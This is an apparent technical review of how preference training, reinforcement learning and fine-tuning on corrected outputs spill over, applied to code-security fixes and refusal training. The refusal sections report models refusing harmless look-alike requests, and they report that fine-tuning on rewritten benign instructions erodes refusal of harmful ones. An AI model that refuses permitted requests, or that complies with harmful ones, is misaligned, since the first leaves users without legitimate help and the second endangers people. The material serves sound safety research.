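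Researchers are still proposing alternatives. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure that keeps the model near its reference. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches without gradients for small changes to the model that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

### The same problem in reinforcement learning

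Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train models to reason, samples several answers to each question. It raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, this amounts to preference training between two groups of answers.

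In one experiment, researchers sampled eight answers to each maths problem, applied one update to the model and measured how the probability of each correct answer changed. They restored the original model before each new problem. Some correct answers gained very little probability, and others lost some. When the update left out the penalty on wrong answers, many correct answers gained several times as much.

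The smallest gains came from problems where a wrong answer was nearly right, or was right but in the wrong format. Such answers are the closest thing in reinforcement learning to a flawed variant. Removing the penalty on wrong answers entirely lowered average performance by 1.3%, so the researchers reduced it only for the tokens that most harmed correct answers. Many of these tokens were key steps in the correct reasoning. Ren likewise recommends softening the penalty on particular tokens of wrong answers, since every token of a correct answer helps to reinforce that answer.

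Correct responses can keep losing probability over a long training run. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Between about steps 60 and 120, correct answers became less likely even as the reward rose. The decline then accelerated until training collapsed.

Text shared by correct and wrong attempts was part of the cause. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so training penalised good first steps because of later mistakes. The researchers added a penalty that applies only when a response becomes less likely, and only to the tokens responsible for the drop. This stabilised training and improved results over ordinary GRPO by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

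Good alternatives can also disappear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that once a valid approach becomes rare, the model stops sampling it and so never gets a signal to restore it. Penalising errors doesn't bring it back, because the probability removed from penalised tokens goes mostly to tokens that are already likely. On maths problems, a model's first choice matched the next token of the reference solution 84% of the time, and one of its top eight choices did 97% of the time. Their method therefore shifts probability from a penalised token towards the original model's other top choices.

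Zhu and colleagues avoided this loss of alternatives by training their models only on failures. That fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the loss needs both halves of the training, because rewarding successes narrows the choices and penalising failures then does not widen them again.

### When a falling preferred probability is harmless

A preferred response is usually one of many good answers, so users are no worse off if probability shifts from it to others that are just as good. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this benign displacement and suggests that it is common in general instruction training, where DPO often works well. In a small test run by Cho and colleagues, DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses. But in their main runs, it raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score to 25.3, from 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning.

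The same could happen in the RSA example. Training a model to prefer 2048 over 1024 might move it towards larger key sizes in general, so that 2048 loses probability to 4096. The corrected function would become less likely, but the code would be no less secure. If the probability went to a variable key size instead, security would depend on the value the caller passed in.

A fall in the probability of the corrected response is more worrying when the acceptable answers are few and closely related. Refusals are the clearest case, because training against one refusal can make all of them less likely, and the main alternative is to comply. A developer can check for this by comparing the model's most likely response to each training prompt before and after training. A change in a refusal's wording is harmless, but if the model now complies where it used to refuse, the training has failed, however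 large the margin between the corrected and flawed responses.

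## Does training on security fixes stop a model from writing the vulnerability?

Training on security fixes usually makes a model write vulnerable code less often, sometimes much less often, but does not stop it entirely. Also penalising the vulnerable version helps further, provided the penalty applies to the tokens that the fix changed.

Code provides the closest available test of spillover because fixed code shares nearly all its text with the flawed version, and an analyser such as CodeQL can count the flaws in thousands of sampled programs. The studies below report how often flaws appear in such samples, so they do not show whether training made a particular flawed function more likely.

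### Restricting the loss to the changed tokens

SVEN (He and Vechev, 2023) freezes the model's weights and trains vectors that go in front of the prompt and steer the model towards secure or vulnerable code. The training data are 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, covering nine types of weakness. The loss concentrates on the tokens that differ within a pair, and an extra term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones. When He and colleagues adapted SVEN to instruction-tuned models, making code secure conflicted with preserving the original predictions, and settings that produced more secure code produced less code that worked.

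Their own method, SafeCoder, fine-tunes the model on security pairs mixed with ordinary instruction data. For a corrected function $y_c$ and a flawed one $y_f$, the security loss is

$$L = -\sum_t m^c_t \log P(y_{c,t}) - \sum_t m^f_t \log\big(1 - P(y_{f,t})\big)$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The masks $m^c$ and $m^f$ are 1 for tokens that differ between the two versions and 0 elsewhere. The second sum is the unlikelihood loss from earlier, restricted to the flaw.

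In the RSA pair, the masks select only 2048 in the corrected function and 1024 in the flawed one. SafeCoder therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of the import line or function header, which removes the main source of spillover in ordinary fine-tuning. The two numbers still compete for probability at the key size, and a training step there can still make a rare flaw more likely if a third option dominates.

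He et al. trained six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 60 coding scenarios. After ordinary instruction tuning, 59% to 70% of the programs the models wrote were secure, compared with 89% to 93% with SafeCoder.

### What the fixes and the penalties each contributed

For two of the models, the researchers also removed parts of the method.

| Training | Secure programs, StarCoder-1B | Secure programs, Phi-2 |
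|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 62.9% | 69.9% |
| SafeCoder without the penalty on flaws | 87.0% | 79.0% |
| SafeCoder without the masks | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Full SafeCoder | 92.1% | 90.9% |

Training on fixes alone cut the share of vulnerable programs from 37.1% to 13.0% for StarCoder-1B and from 30.1% to 21.0% for Phi-2. Any spillover that made some flawed functions more likely was too small to outweigh what the models learned from the fixes.

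The penalty added another 5.1 points on StarCoder-1B and 11.9 on Phi-2. These gains understate its effect because few vulnerable programs were left to remove. It eliminated 39% of them on StarCoder-1B and 57% on Phi-2, where it contributed more than the fixes had. The ablation has only one figure per variant, so some of the difference between the models could be chance.

On StarCoder-1B, training on both versions without masks did worse than training on masked fixes with no penalty. This is probably because, without masks, the two terms push the shared tokens in opposite directions, as described earlier.

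The table has no row for plain fine-tuning on complete fixes, without masks or penalties. Many developers would try this method first, and it is where the shared text should cause the most spillover.

### Fine-tuning on complete fixes

Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that case in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on secure completions only, training each model separately for Python, Java, JavaScript and Go with 54 examples per language.

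| Model | Fall in samples with a weakness | Cases in which a new type of weakness appeared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 15% |
| o4-mini | 63% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 68% | 7.5% |

These falls are averages over the four languages. Averaged over the models instead, the fall ranged from 41% in Java to 87% in Go. SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in an input field, disappeared from all four models' samples.

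These are large effects for so few examples, but the training data covered the same ten scenarios as the main test. The models could have learned the answers to those scenarios without learning much about security. On three new scenarios with familiar types of weakness, the severity-weighted improvement was 83% for GPT-4.1 in Python, compared with 74% on the matching original scenarios, and 61% for the DeepSeek model in Java, compared with 79%.

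#### Weaknesses that arrive with the fix

The last column of the table gives the percentage of scenario and language combinations in which the fine-tuned model produced a type of weakness absent from the original model's samples. There were 40 combinations per model, so 15% means six.

Some of these weaknesses may not have been new. The researchers took ten samples per combination before training and ten after. A weakness that occurs in 10% of the original model's programs has a 35% chance of being absent from ten samples, and it would then look new if it appeared after training.

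Other flaws probably came from the fix itself. Secure code often needs extra steps, and each can go wrong. Across the methods in the study, models that tried to check user input sometimes wrote a regular expression so inefficient that an attacker could use it to stall the program. This differs from spillover because the fix removes the original flaw but introduces a different one.

Prompting usually introduced new weaknesses more often than fine-tuning did. The least effective prompt contained a vulnerable program and an instruction not to write code like it. This prompt reduced the number of samples with a weakness by only 4% to 23%, depending on the model, and in JavaScript it increased the number on average. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues suggest that the insecure example may reinforce the pattern it is meant to prevent. A flawed example in a prompt comes with an instruction rather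 than a penalty, and the model has to apply that instruction correctly.

### Does the lesson reach other vulnerabilities?

SafeCoder's benefits did not extend reliably to types of weakness missing from its training data.

| Share of secure programs after | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | 57.7% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| SafeCoder | 67.4% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

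Only Mistral-7B improved substantially. Training on the fixes did not consistently make unrelated flaws more common.

Similarly, in an ablation, He and colleagues trained Phi-2 with SafeCoder's method but only SVEN's smaller dataset. On the main test, 69.2% of the model's programs were secure, slightly fewer than after ordinary instruction tuning. Many of the test scenarios involved weaknesses that the smaller dataset did not cover.

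Broader data seem to change this. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) used about 10,000 pairs of vulnerable and secure Python programs, written by GPT-4o and covering 431 categories of weakness. The researchers removed every category that appeared in two test sets and trained StarCoder2-7B on the rest. On SecurityEval, one of those test sets, 16.6% of the model's programs were insecure, compared with 11.4% after training on the full data and 56.3% before this training. But categories of weakness overlap, so with hundreds of them in the data, a removed category is likely to resemble one the model trained on.

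### Preference training on the changed tokens

The same study introduced localized preference optimization, which combines SafeCoder's masks with a loss that compares the two versions. It adapts SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and divides each response's log-probability by its length. The localized margin is

$$\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \sum_t m^c_t \log P(y_{c,t}) - \frac{\beta}{|y_f|} \sum_t m^f_t \log P(y_{f,t})$$

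and the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma(\Delta - \gamma) - \alpha \sum_t (1 - m^c_t) \log P(y_{c,t})$$

The first term favours the changed tokens of the fix over those of the flaw. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on the rest of the corrected response, meant to preserve the model's ability to write working code. The researchers set β to 10, γ to 5.4 and α to 0.05.

Suppose both RSA functions have 40 tokens. The margin Δ is then a quarter of the difference between the log-probabilities of 2048 and 1024. If the two numbers are equally likely, the loss pushes on each with a weight of about 0.249. If 1024 is 22,000 times less likely than 2048, the weight is still 0.237. An unlikelihood penalty would have almost vanished in that case, so the localized loss is better suited than the penalty to flaws that are already rare.

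Before preference training, the researchers fine-tuned each model to write an explanation of the possible flaw followed by the secure code. These are the shares of insecure programs on SecurityEval:

| Training | Phi-2 | CodeLlama-7B | Mistral-7B | StarCoder2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.3% | 31.1% | 27.4% | 31.6% |
| DPO | 27.5% | 29.9% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
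| SimPO | 28.8% | 32.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Localized loss | 20.9% | 15.6% | 14.7% | 11.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed nearly half of the insecure programs without any penalty, though the explanations probably contributed. The localized loss then removed 29% to 64% of those that remained. It did less well on another test set, Asleep, where almost 60% of StarCoder2's programs were still insecure and Phi-2 did worse than after supervised fine-tuning.

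#### Why whole-response pairs added almost nothing

DPO and SimPO used the same flawed programs in training, but their SecurityEval scores stayed within two points of supervised fine-tuning. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* attributes this to applying the loss to every token, which weakens the signal from the few tokens that determine security.

The arithmetic suggests two ways this could happen. One is that in SimPO, shared tokens don't cancel if the fix and the flaw differ in length. Suppose the fix has 44 tokens, the flaw has 40, they share the first 36, and β is 10. Each shared token then gets a net downward push of about 0.023, compared with 0.25 for a changed token in the flaw. Together, the shared tokens get more than three times the push on one changed token.

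Both methods have trouble with the text after the change, because training can widen the margin there without changing how often the model writes the flaw. If 50 tokens follow 1024 and each becomes 20% less likely, the margin grows by about 11, but the model writes 1024 as often as before. With a β of 0.1, DPO would by then have halved the weight on that pair.

Another possible explanation is that preference training changed the models very little, since the DPO and SimPO models scored close to the fine-tuned ones on most tests, including ordinary programming. Stronger settings might have achieved more, but the likelihood displacement described earlier would then be a concern. These results neither show it nor rule it out.

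#### When the fixes are still vulnerable

Analysers found a security issue in 37.4% of the programs GPT-4o offered as fixes, and in 12.7% after it revised them once using the analysers' feedback. When StarCoder2 was trained on the unrevised fixes with the localized loss, it wrote insecure programs 30.7% of the time. Training on the revised fixes with the same loss reduced this to 11.4%.

Discarding the remaining faulty fixes left the result almost unchanged, at 11.7%. Two more rounds of revision made the code overcomplicated, and the model trained on it did slightly worse on both security and ordinary programming. A developer with limited time therefore seems better off checking the corrections once than applying a more elaborate loss to unchecked ones.

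### Do fixes and flaws change the weights in the same way?

In *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence on spillover. For each of six code models, they fine-tuned one copy on fixes and another on the matching flaws. They then compared the two copies' task vectors, which are the differences between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it.

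With supervised fine-tuning, the vectors pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.33 to 0.77. If the two vectors are equally long, each can be split into a part they share and a part that has the opposite sign in the other vector. The shared part then accounts for 67% to 88% of the squared length. Training on the flaws would thus have taught the model most of what it learned from the fixes, such as how to write this kind of program.

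This would be expected if training on a fix also raises the probability of its flaw. But overlap in weights does not measure that probability, and the small part that separates the two versions may strongly affect which one the model writes.

With the localized loss, the similarity fell to between −0.73 and 0.03. The loss itself causes part of that fall, because training towards the flaws reverses its preference term. Only the fine-tuning term on the remaining text still moves both copies in the same direction.

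Wang and colleagues then used the vectors to change the model directly:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{secure}} - 1.5 \, \tau_{\text{insecure}}$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's weights and the two τ terms are the task vectors from localized training. Subtracting the insecure vector reduces or reverses the shared part and strengthens the part that separates fixes from flaws. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from 60.0% to 96.0%. With the secure vector alone, it was 80.2%. Across the six models, leaving out the insecure vector lowered that share by 4 to 20 points.

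These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose the factor of 1.5 based on results from the same 17 scenarios used in the main comparison. The secure vector also came from training that already included flawed programs, so the 80.2% did not come from fixes alone.

### DeepGuard and the limits of training on fixes

*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of fixes that taught a model nothing measurable about security. The method combines ordinary fine-tuning on secure programs with a term that keeps the model close to its original predictions. It also trains a small security analyser on the model's hidden states to score secure programs above vulnerable ones. While the model writes, DeepGuard adds a fixed bias to its logits that favours tokens common in secure training examples over those common in vulnerable ones.

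On Seed-Coder-8B, the complete method raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 61.8% to 80.7%. Without the bias applied during code generation, the trained model scored 61.5%, about the same as the untrained one. Its score on an ordinary programming test rose slightly, from 77.4% to 79.6%.

This fits the idea that fine-tuning on whole programs mainly teaches what fixes and flaws share. DeepGuard's analyser learns to tell them apart, but no part of the training loss directly lowers the probability of a vulnerable token. The loss term that keeps the model close to its original predictions may also have stopped it from learning more from the fixes. The result comes from only one model, and plain fine-tuning on fixes did help in the experiments with GPT-4.1 and the other commercial models.

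Huang and colleagues also found that models represent the distinction better than their outputs suggest. They trained simple classifiers to detect vulnerable code from the hidden states at each layer. In four of five models, the classifiers worked best on a middle or upper layer and less well on the last one. A model may therefore contain information about a flaw that does little to affect the next token it writes.

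### Earlier results under new tests

Later teams have disagreed on how well the older methods work. The figures below, from two 2026 studies with closely related test set-ups, show the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's programs that were both secure and working.

| Method | Huang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 69.6% | 66.5% |
| SVEN | 70.5% | 75.8% |
| SafeCoder | 52.7% | 77.9% |
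| DeepGuard | 80.8% | 80.5% |
| Task vectors | not tested | 90.4% |

The two studies' results are nearly the same for DeepGuard but differ by 25 points for SafeCoder, enough to make SafeCoder look harmful in one study and helpful in the other. Wang and colleagues used SafeCoder's original data and default settings. The gap most likely comes from details of how each team retrained the model, so a single comparison table is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

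A model can stop writing the vulnerability it was trained to avoid and still write others in the same program, so the results also depend on how a secure program is defined. He and colleagues counted only the weakness that each scenario was designed to elicit. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* counted every issue that two analysers found, and 49.8% of the programs that a StarCoder2 model trained with SafeCoder wrote for SecurityEval were insecure. On a different test set, LLMSecEval, three of the four SafeCoder models produced insecure programs more often than the same models without SafeCoder training.

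#### What an analyser misses

Analysers such as CodeQL look for known patterns, so they miss some flaws and report others that are harmless. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues checked their samples with a second analyser, Semgrep. The overlap between the two sets of findings was 0.67, where 1 means complete agreement. Two outside reviewers examined 96 programs, and their initial agreement with the original assessments was 0.94 and 0.78.

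Some tests also failed to measure what they were designed for. One scenario was meant to test whether a model's output would let users upload dangerous types of file, but the analysis never detected that weakness in any model's original output. The scenario's score came from other weaknesses that the analysis found there.

Researchers often also use the analyser to help choose the training data. He et al. used CodeQL both to confirm that patches removed a vulnerability and to judge the trained models. This could reward code that avoids the patterns CodeQL detects without being safer. Running real attacks against the programs would be a better check, but it would take much more work.

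#### Secure code that does not work

A program that fails to do its job may contain no vulnerability for an analyser to find. The localized loss shows how far this can distort a result. These are the figures for StarCoder2-7B when the researchers removed one component at a time:

| Training | Insecure programs on SecurityEval | Ordinary programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
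| Without fine-tuning on the unchanged text | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without written explanations of the flaw | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 31.6% | 38.2% |

The model that wrote insecure code least often had also lost more than a quarter of its ability to solve ordinary problems. The researchers found that without the fine-tuning term, models could achieve a low loss by writing incoherent code or code that would not parse. But that term also raises the probability of the text that the fix and the flaw share, so keeping the model useful may also reinforce the flaw to some extent.

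The full method did not preserve every model's ability to solve ordinary problems. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 28.7% after training with the localized loss. SafeCoder caused smaller drops. All six of its models scored 0.9 to 2.7 points lower on HumanEval, a standard programming test, than after ordinary instruction tuning.

DeepGuard's bias on the logits caused a similar drop in performance. On the same test, Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% of the problems with the bias and 79.6% without it. Developers can switch the bias off when security matters less, which they can't do when the penalty is part of the weights.

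#### A cheaper alternative

A developer could also leave the model unchanged, sample several programs and keep the best. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, compared this approach with 66 techniques for improving the quality of generated code, including its security, all on the recent model Gemma 4 31B. Of the 66 techniques, 51 appeared to improve on a single sample, but only one beat the best of several samples by more than the margin of error on the quality it was meant to improve. With so many comparisons, that one success could easily be due to chance.

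Security techniques reduced the number of issues analysers found far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both secure and working. Kadam also tested ten techniques in more detail on four models, and fine-tuning beat repeated sampling only on issue counts from the analyser used in the technique.

Developers pay for repeated sampling on every request but for fine-tuning only once. Repeated sampling also works only if the model sometimes writes a secure version. If the model almost always writes 1024-bit keys, four samples will usually all be weak, and training on 2048-bit keys is the better remedy.

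## What happens to nearby prompts when unsafe answers are replaced with safe ones?

Training on safe answers makes a model less likely to help with harmful requests, including ones outside the training data. The model often also starts refusing harmless requests that look harmful. Training a model to answer harmless requests that it used to refuse can also make it comply with harmful ones.

A safe answer to a harmful request usually differs from the unsafe one from the first word, whereas a security fix shares nearly all its text with the flawed code. The shared text that caused spillover in the RSA example therefore matters little here. Most of the spillover is from one prompt to another and depends on how similar the prompts are and what their safe answers have in common.

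### Training on revised answers

The best-known early example is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The assistant answered, criticised its answer using one of 16 written principles, and rewrote it. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app, then replaced that answer with a warning about privacy and the law. It made four revisions per prompt, and the first almost always removed most of the harm.

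The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on revisions for about 183,000 prompts, mixed with the assistant's ordinary answers to about 135,000 requests for help. They used supervised fine-tuning, with no penalty on the harmful drafts. Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation found the new model less harmful than the helpful-only assistant, but more harmful than an assistant trained by reinforcement learning on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They found it less helpful than either assistant.

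Training on safe answers alone therefore produced part of the improvement. But the comparison doesn't show whether the harmful drafts became less likely, because fine-tuning started from the pretrained model, not from the assistant that wrote the drafts.

A second stage added a signal against bad answers. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one. A preference model trained on these choices supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the final model as significantly less harmful than both the supervised model and the assistants trained on human feedback. The instructions somewhat favoured the final model, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained objection to an evasive answer when both were equally harmless.

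Too much training at this stage made the model overly harsh, and it added stock reassurances, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### How the wording of the safe answer matters

The revisions in *Constitutional AI* explained what was wrong with a request, whereas many safety datasets use short stock refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. The researchers fine-tuned three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, then on 10,000 more harmless examples. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after the second round.

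| Safe answers used in training | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 49% → 75% | 24% → 87% | 42% → 80% |
| A chat model's usual answers | 47% → 64% | 18% → 73% | 38% → 69% |
| Explanations specific to the request | 29% → 59% | 11% → 70% | 35% → 61% |

Explanations did best in every column, but even the models trained on them gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests after the harmless fine-tuning.

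Zhang and colleagues argue that a stock refusal is an isolated habit that a model learns quickly and loses just as quickly. On Llama-3-8B, the gradient for a stock refusal was eight times as large as the gradient for a natural explanation, and the two pointed in almost unrelated directions. An arbitrary fixed sentence produced a gradient about as large as the refusal's. These measurements cover only the output layer and four prompts, and they don't separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its content.

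The improvement in safety also looks smaller under a stricter test. A safety classifier flagged 92.5% of the answers from a Llama-3-8B model without safety training, 44.6% after training on stock refusals and 35.6% after training on explanations. But the share of answers with specific, usable harmful content fell much less, from 27.5% to 23.5% and 20.8% respectively. Many of the flagged answers that training eliminated therefore lacked such content.

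#### Refusals without the refusal

The wording of safe answers also affects how models respond to harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split safe answers into a stock refusal and the reason for it, then trained pretrained models on different combinations of the two. Each training set had 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary ones. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how often it complied with requests from two harmful test sets and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to blow up a balloon.

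| Safe answer used in training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reason, then refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
| Refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the request | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

The model trained with a refusal at the start of every safe answer rejected most of the look-alike prompts. Leaving out the refusals reduced safety only slightly and didn't make the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

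Kim and Kim conclude that stock refusals encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. The earlier kernel analysis suggests how. If every safe answer starts with "Sorry", each training example raises the probability of the same first token, and the effects add up on any prompt with a similar hidden state. An opening such as "Counterfeiting money is illegal" would make little sense after a question about balloons.

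Zhang and colleagues, however, found that their models refused harmless look-alikes about as often after training on explanations as after training on stock refusals. This may be because their explanations could still contain refusals, whereas Kim and Kim had removed refusals from theirs.

### How far refusals spread

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how over-refusal changes with distance from the training data. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of the harmful requests used in training. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time.

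The study tested a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards had been removed, before and after training it to refuse. The training loss gave ordinary examples four times the weight of refusals.

| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Reworded slightly | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0% | 45.4% |

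Refusals became less common with distance from the original requests, as expected if the effect depends on similarity between prompts, but they declined slowly. At the greatest distance, where the filing-cabinet request asks only how to obtain documents safely from an office, the model still refused nearly half of the requests, and 96% when refusals were the only training data.

#### Measuring similarity at the first token

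*Discern Truth from Falsehood* traces over-refusal to the tangent kernel, the measure of how strongly a training step on one prompt moves the output on another. To simplify the calculation, the researchers use only the first token, which largely determines whether a model refuses. For a training prompt $x$ and another prompt $x'$, they approximate the ratio

$$S(x', x) = \frac{\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F}{\lVert K(x', x') \rVert_F}$$

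A value near 1 means that training on $x$ moves the first-token logits for $x'$ about as strongly as training on $x'$ itself would. They averaged this value over 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high before safety training and remained so throughout, so ordinary fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them.

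The ratio doesn't show direction, but the researchers also tracked the total probability of a list of refusal openings, such as "I cannot". This total rose for harmful prompts and look-alikes together, and early in training it reached about 10% even for a question about how hurricanes form. It is a rough measure because the list includes longer versions of the same openings, which counts some text twice. Still, the rise is direct evidence that refusal probability spilled over to other prompts, and it appeared before the model started refusing ordinary questions outright.

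#### Separating the prompts before training

The remedy in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* is a short stage before safety training. It uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes, without any answers. A contrastive loss pulls together the activations of prompts from the same group at a middle layer and pushes the two groups apart, most strongly where the model confuses them. The layers after that one stay frozen. Under some simplifying assumptions, the researchers prove that

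$$\lVert K(x', x) \rVert_F \leq c \, h_{x'}^\top Q \, h_x + \text{a small error}$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the activations at that layer, and $c$ and $Q$ depend on the rest of the network. Pushing the activations apart lowers the right-hand side. A lower ceiling doesn't guarantee a smaller kernel, but the researchers also measured the kernel afterwards and found that the similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes had fallen substantially.

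They then trained each model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The look-alike column averages four test sets and leaves out XSTest, which supplied the look-alikes for the contrastive stage.

| Model | Training | Complied with look-alikes | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals only | 78% | 72% |
| | Look-alikes added to the data | 78% | 77% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 88% | 81% |
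| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusals only | 72% | 95% |
| | Look-alikes added to the data | 78% | 95% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals only | 82% | 93% |
| | Look-alikes added to the data | 82% | 91% |
| | Contrastive stage first | 92% | 91% |

The contrastive stage removed around half of the unnecessary refusals with little loss of safety, but it lowered performance elsewhere. When a judge model compared answers from the two larger models with and without this stage, it chose the answers from the models with the stage only 46% of the time. Llama's score on one set of science questions also fell from 45% to 39%.

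Adding the look-alikes directly to the training data, with helpful answers, had much less effect. Xue and colleagues had more success with that approach, probably because their harmless requests came from the same prompts the model was learning to refuse. For the harmless part of the training data, they compared 248 of these matched requests with about 22,000 general instructions. The Llama 3 model refused 96% of school maths problems when trained with the general instructions and 1% when trained with the matched requests. The 96% rate is extreme, and other training recipes avoid it.

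Training with the matched requests made the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. It failed to refuse 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 1.4% after training with general instructions. It still refused 59% of a hard set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 17% before any safety training.

A different remedy sets limits for each prompt separately. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, require the probability of a refusal to stay above a floor for every harmful training prompt and below a ceiling for every safe one. Each prompt has its own penalty weight, which grows while the model breaks that prompt's limit, so a good average can't make up for bad behaviour on a few prompts. The ceiling applies only to safe prompts in the training data, so these need to include safe prompts that resemble harmful ones.

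### When correcting needless refusals makes a model less safe

The same similarity can also make a model less safe. Bai and colleagues had already found that the helpful-only assistant became more harmful during training, probably because it was becoming more willing to help with anything. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a safety-trained model to answer harmless prompts it had refused also makes it stop refusing harmful ones.

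In the first experiment, the researchers added alarming keywords to ordinary instructions and kept the original harmless answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused many of the altered instructions. After 300 training steps, the researchers measured how many of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests the model no longer refused. Each cell gives the refusal rate on the altered instructions before training, then the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse after training.

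| Position of the keywords | One keyword | Two keywords | Four keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100%, then 13% | 81%, then 9% | 100%, then 17% |
| At the end | 72%, then 9% | 64%, then 6% | 94%, then 5% |
| Scattered | 33%, then 11% | 43%, then 32% | 91%, then 69% |

The last column has the clearest comparison. Four keywords caused almost the same number of refusals whether they were at the end or scattered through the text, but correcting those refusals did far more damage when the keywords were scattered.

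Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. When the keywords always come last, the model can learn to ignore the end of the prompt, and this doesn't affect how it handles harmful requests without such an ending. When the keywords are scattered, there is no simple rule to learn, so the model becomes less inclined to refuse in general. The correction must also be large for this to happen, since a single scattered keyword caused few refusals and did little harm. Each cell in the table comes from one training run, so small differences between cells are not meaningful.

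#### Rewritten prompts with harmless answers

For the main experiment, the researchers rewrote whole instructions and kept the answers the same. A search program built each new instruction token by token, choosing words that read naturally and raised the probability of "I can't fulfill that request." A safety classifier removed about 9% of the pairs, and a second classifier flagged none of the final set.

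Three safety-trained models then learned from 1,000 of these examples. A judge model rated their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Each cell gives the average ratings for AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, in that order.

| Model | Original instructions | Rewritten instructions | Openly harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0, 1.7, 1.5 | 2.6, 2.5, 2.7 | 4.7, 3.5, 4.0 |
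| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1, 1.7, 1.4 | 2.8, 2.8, 2.7 | 4.6, 3.5, 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 4.6, 3.2, 3.6 |

Training on the rewritten instructions caused much of the damage that training on openly harmful data did, although neither the prompts nor the answers were harmful. On the training prompts, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 34.2% to 1.9%. It refused ordinary instructions about as often as before, so it had not simply broken down.

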